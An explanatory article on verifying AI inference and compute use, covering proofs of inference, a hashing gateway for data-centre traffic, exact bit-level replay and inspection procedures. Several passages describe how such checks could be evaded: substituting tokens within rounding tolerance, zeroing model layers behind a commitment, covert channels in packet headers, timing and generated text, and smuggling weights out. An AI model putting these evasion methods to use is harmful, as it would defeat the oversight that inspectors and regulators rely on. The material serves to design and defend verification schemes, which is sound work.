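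*FlashProve-Next* argues that a proof should concern the model customers actually use, so it rejects the integer model. It proves random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation and allows for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth makes proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation.

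Other schemes build on private inference, in which the provider computes on a request that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) introduces one such method, logit fingerprinting. The customer hides a few test tokens in the request and already knows which logits the right model gives for them. If the returned logits match, the provider probably ran that model. The provider can't run the right model on the test tokens alone, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

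The test adds very little work only for customers who already use private inference, which is much slower than ordinary inference. Somebody also has to run the right model beforehand to obtain the logits. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme rather than the Meta model, also combines privacy with verification by delegating the model's matrix-vector multiplications.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the customer still has to find out what the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) exploits this gap. A verifier accepts if some set of weights fits the commitment and makes the declared architecture produce the output, even if those weights perform poorly or take little compute to run.

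For example, each layer of a language model adds its result to the numbers that pass through it. If a provider sets the last weights in a layer to zero, the layer adds nothing. The provider could advertise a model with 80 layers, commit to weights that make 70 of them add nothing, and run only the other ten. Its proofs would be valid, and customers couldn't see the zeros because the proofs hide the weights.

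An independent evaluator can close much of this gap by requiring proofs during its own tests and publishing the commitment they refer to. Customers can then check that their own proofs refer to the same commitment. When the provider has to make a new commitment, it would also need to show that the weights haven't changed. For open models, Sable's solution is simpler because anyone can recompute its commitment from the published weights.

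The verifier also needs the exact input, so a provider that adds secret instructions to every request would have to reveal them before a customer could check the proof. *FlashProve-Next* is designed to keep such instructions hidden by including them in the commitment.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs of inference to check what a company's chips are doing. 孙 notes that the proofs show the inference took place, but not that the company wasn't training another model at the same time.

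A proof also doesn't show that an answer is true. If the committed model's top choice for the capital of Peru is "Cusco", the provider can prove that the model chose "Cusco", and a proof that it chose "Lima", the correct answer, will fail.

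## Hashing a data centre's traffic and replaying it

A cryptographic proof like FlashProve's doesn't show what else the same chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that no result can leave over the network without a record.

The verifier, here an inspector working for the other state, receives only the hashes, and the provider keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data behind it. A protected facility then checks that the data matches the hash and replays the computation that supposedly produced the data. The provider can't substitute more favourable data in the meantime, because the hashes commit it to the original traffic.

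### One packet's way through the gateway

Suppose a server sends the answer "Lima" as a single packet. The packet has a payload, which contains the token and some formatting, and a header with delivery details. The data centre encrypts its traffic for the internet only after the gateway, so the payload is still readable at this point. The packet then goes through four steps:

1. **Cleaning the header.** Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a dishonest provider could hide messages in them. A device called an active warden sets unused bits to zero and replaces freely chosen numbers, such as port numbers, with random ones. It keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right connection.
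2. **Fixing the timing.** The moment at which a packet leaves could also carry a message, so the warden holds packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. **Hashing the payload.** A separate processor hashes the payload together with those of neighbouring packets.
4. **Sending the hash.** The hash travels to the verifier over its own optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre sends part of the light to the provider, who computes the same hash from its own records and compares the two.

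The "Lima" packet continues to the customer. An incoming question takes the same path in the opposite direction.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

The gateway gets random numbers for the header fields from a joint coin flip between two devices, one from each side. The warden could instead fill the fields by a fixed rule, which would be easy to check, but outsiders could then predict the values and hijack connections. Random values prevent this, but anyone who generated them alone could use them to hide messages.

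Each device picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both have published, they reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the numbers with an exclusive or. If the provider's device picked 0110 and the verifier's picked 1011, the result is 1101.

The commitments prevent the device that reveals its number second from choosing that number to control the result, so the result is random as long as at least one device picked its number at random. The devices prepare these values in advance and the warden uses them in order, so packets don't have to wait. Both sides know which value comes next and can check that the warden used it.

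### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A single gateway chip that both states trusted would be simpler, but there is no accepted way to show that a complex chip has no hidden functions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

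The gateway instead lets each side watch the processors it distrusts:

| Part of the gateway | What could go wrong | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Warden | The new header values carry a message | Both sides compare them with the agreed random numbers |
| Hash processor, which the verifier relies on | It sends out customer data along with the hashes | The provider recomputes every hash |
| Relay for the hashes, which the provider relies on | It alters the hashes | The verifier's hash processor reads the relay's output |

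The relay turns each hash from light into an electrical signal and sends it on as a new light signal at a fixed time. This removes anything the hash processor might have hidden in the original light or its timing.

Both sides have to trust the splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused so that the light divides between them. A splitter contains no logic, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

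### What the provider has to store

Suppose a data centre produces one million tokens per second and sends each one separately, in about 200 bytes of formatting. The provider then has to store

1,000,000 × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 17.3 terabytes a day

The verifier would store another 2.8 terabytes a day with one 32-byte hash per token, but only another 28 gigabytes a day with one hash per 100 tokens.

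Cankaya and colleagues make the same calculation for 100,000 GPUs that produce 2,000 tokens per second each, or 200 times as many tokens. The data comes to 1,260 petabytes a year and the hashes to 200 petabytes. Storing the data would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, at €500 per 28-terabyte drive, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This covers a single copy on bare drives, without servers, power or backups. However, the token itself takes up only a few of the 200 bytes stored per token, so a provider that stored only the tokens and rebuilt the formatting would need far less space.

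Grouping the packets also protects customers' privacy. If each hash covered one token in a known format, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could uncover sequences of almost seven plausible tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing a longer run of packets together.

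Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the server sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the provider records this in an index. If the verifier picks that hash, the provider sends both prompts and both answers to the facility, which replays the runs, rebuilds the 150 payloads and hashes them. Covering more packets with each hash saves storage but requires more computation per check, so checking a single hash of a month's traffic would mean replaying the whole month.

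### How much of it exists

The gateway is still a design, which Cankaya and colleagues simulated in Python at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that the parts already exist. Other researchers have built a warden from a programmable network switch, and the German stock exchange uses 60 network taps to record its traffic. In theory, 12 hashing circuits on a $4,000 chip could process 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 that the 100,000 GPUs would send. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

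In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is creating a pilot system for recomputation with network taps. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has also prototyped a simpler measure, a limit on how much data can flow between groups of chips. The limit is meant to block training, which needs a lot of such traffic, while still letting the chips answer customers. Cankaya's draft lists a warden hardwired into a chip's logic as not yet built, and no complete gateway appears to have been tested publicly.

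### Why the replay should be exact

After the headers are cleaned, the largest remaining place to hide a message is the text the model generates. A statistical check like DiFR has to accept some tokens that differ from the replay, and a dishonest provider could choose these tokens to carry a message.

With a good statistical check, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token could still get through. For 200,000 GPUs at 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes the GPUs work at full capacity and the provider controls every answer. If the replay reproduced every token exactly, the provider could no longer pass off changed tokens as rounding differences, and this channel would close.

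Exact replay requires the input, the seed and the sampling settings, along with five facts about the run:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, at the precision the provider served
- how the GPUs divided the model between them
- the versions of the software and any custom kernels
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

The first four rarely change. The batch size changes all the time, but recording it takes only one number per step. If the server reads prompts for some requests and writes answers for others in the same step, the record also has to include each request's stage and length.

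### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Another solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines found that with these kernels, the 1,000 runs that had produced 80 different answers all produced the same answer.

The kernels also made the server slower. In a timing test by Thinking Machines, standard software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, or 62% longer than the standard. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% of throughput, but that figure seems to describe the matrix multiplication alone. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used serving program, has adopted batch-invariant kernels too.

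Much of the slowdown comes from processors that sit idle when there are few requests, because a batch-invariant kernel can't split long sums among the GPU's processors as freely as an ordinary kernel can.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes a way around this for attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. If a GPU has 100 processors and 110 requests, for example, one kernel assigns a processor to each of the first 100 requests. A second kernel then splits each of the remaining ten across several processors, but adds the partial results in the same order as the first kernel. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, which isn't batch-invariant.

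DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal overall and negligible for attention during generation. Its description of the kernels includes no timings, so the overhead is hard to compare with the 62%. The description does show that a large mixture-of-experts model can run this way.

Batch-invariant kernels could help a provider hide requests from inspectors, because adding secret requests to a batch would not change the answers to the declared ones. With ordinary kernels, an extra request often changes the last bits of the other requests' activations, which exposes a falsely declared batch size. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the inspectors want to check.

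### Bit-for-bit replay without special kernels

In June 2026, Cankaya showed that a verifier who knows the five facts can reproduce ordinary inference bit for bit. With all conditions fixed, models from several families gave identical results on every run, usually on texts of about 10,000 tokens. The only exceptions were a few integer-quantized models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. The H100 and H200 also matched each other exactly, so the verifier doesn't always need the same type of GPU as the provider.

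Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates the rounding of a particular GPU. It has to get three things right:

- **Multiplication and addition.** An A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total. It lines them all up with the largest one and cuts off any bits that don't fit into a 26-bit window. The emulator does the same with whole numbers.
- **Special functions.** GPUs use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the hardware and saved the results in a table.
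- **Order of addition.** Nvidia's library picks a kernel according to the shape of the matrices. The emulator uses a catalogue of these choices.

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. On an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100, the emulator reproduced every value the tests compared in a feed-forward block. On the A100, it also reproduced all 71 million values in an attention block for a text of 4,000 tokens. The emulator also matched a run through the whole model, but only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

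Some of these matches depended on which kernels the GPU used. The L40 results matched when the GPU used CUTLASS, an open library. With Nvidia's standard library, up to 71% of the values at one step differed, mostly in the last bit or two. On the H100, 37.9% of the values at one step differed for a 100-token text, because the standard library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens.

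The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, other manufacturers' chips or training. Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in the mixture-of-experts code, so support for those models may be easy to add. Training is harder to emulate because some common kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek avoids this by giving each processor its own space for partial sums and adding them in a fixed order at the end.

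Exact replay can also detect changes that a statistical comparison misses. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, using a different 4-bit format changed the results 21 to 27 times as much as the change of hardware did. Using a different batch size changed them no more than the change of hardware did, so only an exact replay would expose secret requests in a batch.

The provider can hash only the last layer's activations for the last token, which depend on almost everything that came before, rather than store all the activations. An ordinary cryptographic hash works because the verifier can reproduce the rounding. However, a verifier with real GPUs would probably lose the saving from a single parallel pass, because it would have to repeat the original steps to get the same rounding.

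### Checking a few thousand runs

Verifiers can use slow replays because they need few of them. If 0.1% of the provider's records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the provider has a million records or a billion.

Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. By raw speed, three large server CPUs would be enough. Emulating the rounding multiplies this by at least ten, so about 30 is more realistic. For 32,000 requests a day of 100,000 tokens each, the estimate rises to about 2,750 CPUs.

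The 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, so if a provider falsifies whole batches, the verifier has in effect drawn only 50 samples. The chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of requests then falls from 96% to 5%. The verifier could avoid this by drawing each request from a different batch. The emulator should be able to check a request on its own, because the contents of the other requests in the batch don't affect the result.

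### The inspection system around the gateway

In MIRI's design, the gateway only collects evidence. The provider keeps a list of what each series of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed auditing room inside the provider's building. The provider's secrets therefore never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

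The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system receives the data, checks it against the hashes, replays the run and looks for forbidden uses. A verdict leaves the room only if all the systems agree, and by default it reveals only whether the chosen hashes passed.

Replaying a large model takes powerful chips, which are also the hardest to trust. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer, which it does trust, to supervise ordinary GPUs. The small computer gives the GPUs the inputs but not the provider's claimed result, and compares the outputs itself, so a sabotaged GPU can't just copy the claimed result.

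If the provider can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the record may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

Cankaya thinks cryptographic proofs could replace the auditing room, because the verifier's machines would then never handle the provider's data. Today's proofs mostly work with whole numbers, and extending them to cover exact GPU rounding is an open problem, according to the draft.

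### Objections and replies

**Undeclared sites.** The gateway monitors only data centres the verifier knows about. A commenter on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that the scheme therefore needs a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem is important, but left it out of the design and expects solutions to be more political than technical. Another commenter warned that strict monitoring would push serious work to secret sites.

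A provider could train a forbidden model and keep it inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway stops results from being exported but does not stop the computation. They argue that almost any useful result is too large for the small hidden channels that remain. This holds for a trained model, but a short answer from the model could still get through.

Other checks would have to cover this gap. The verifier could compare the declared work with the chips' capacity, since chips kept busy by declared work have little left for secret work. It could also have the provider fill the machines' memory with random data, which would erase anything hidden there, and then ask for random parts of that data to check that it did. MIRI's draft estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their built-in disks.

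**Physical inspection.** The hashes are of little use if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden cable or radio signals. The plan therefore needs guards, sensors, wiring inspections, and jamming or filtering of stray signals. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building. The auditing room needs much stricter protection, because it contains the verifier's machines alongside the provider's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

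Exact replay can verify the model's answers, but not the temperature readings, precise times and error reports that servers also include in outgoing payloads, because no replay can reproduce them. The hashes commit the provider to this data, so an audit can measure how much of it there is, and an agreement could set a limit. A provider could also signal by faking breakdowns, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit a day. Incoming data is harder to control, because customers can write whatever they like in their prompts. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem open.

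**The burden on honest providers.** One commenter called exact replay a re-engineering nightmare because one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break it. Cankaya answered that inference is normally repeatable under fixed conditions, and the commenter accepted this but maintained the objection for training. Each training step starts from the state left by the previous step, so checking a randomly chosen step requires far more stored data than checking an answer. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

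**False alarms.** Random checks deter cheating only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. The most ambiguous alarms would come from software that judges whether a use is forbidden. The same commenter pointed out that a cheater could pass off real violations as the software's mistakes until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously. MIRI's draft proposes measuring the usual false alarms before the system goes live, then agreeing on how to investigate new ones. It doesn't describe the investigation procedure, which the two states would have to negotiate.
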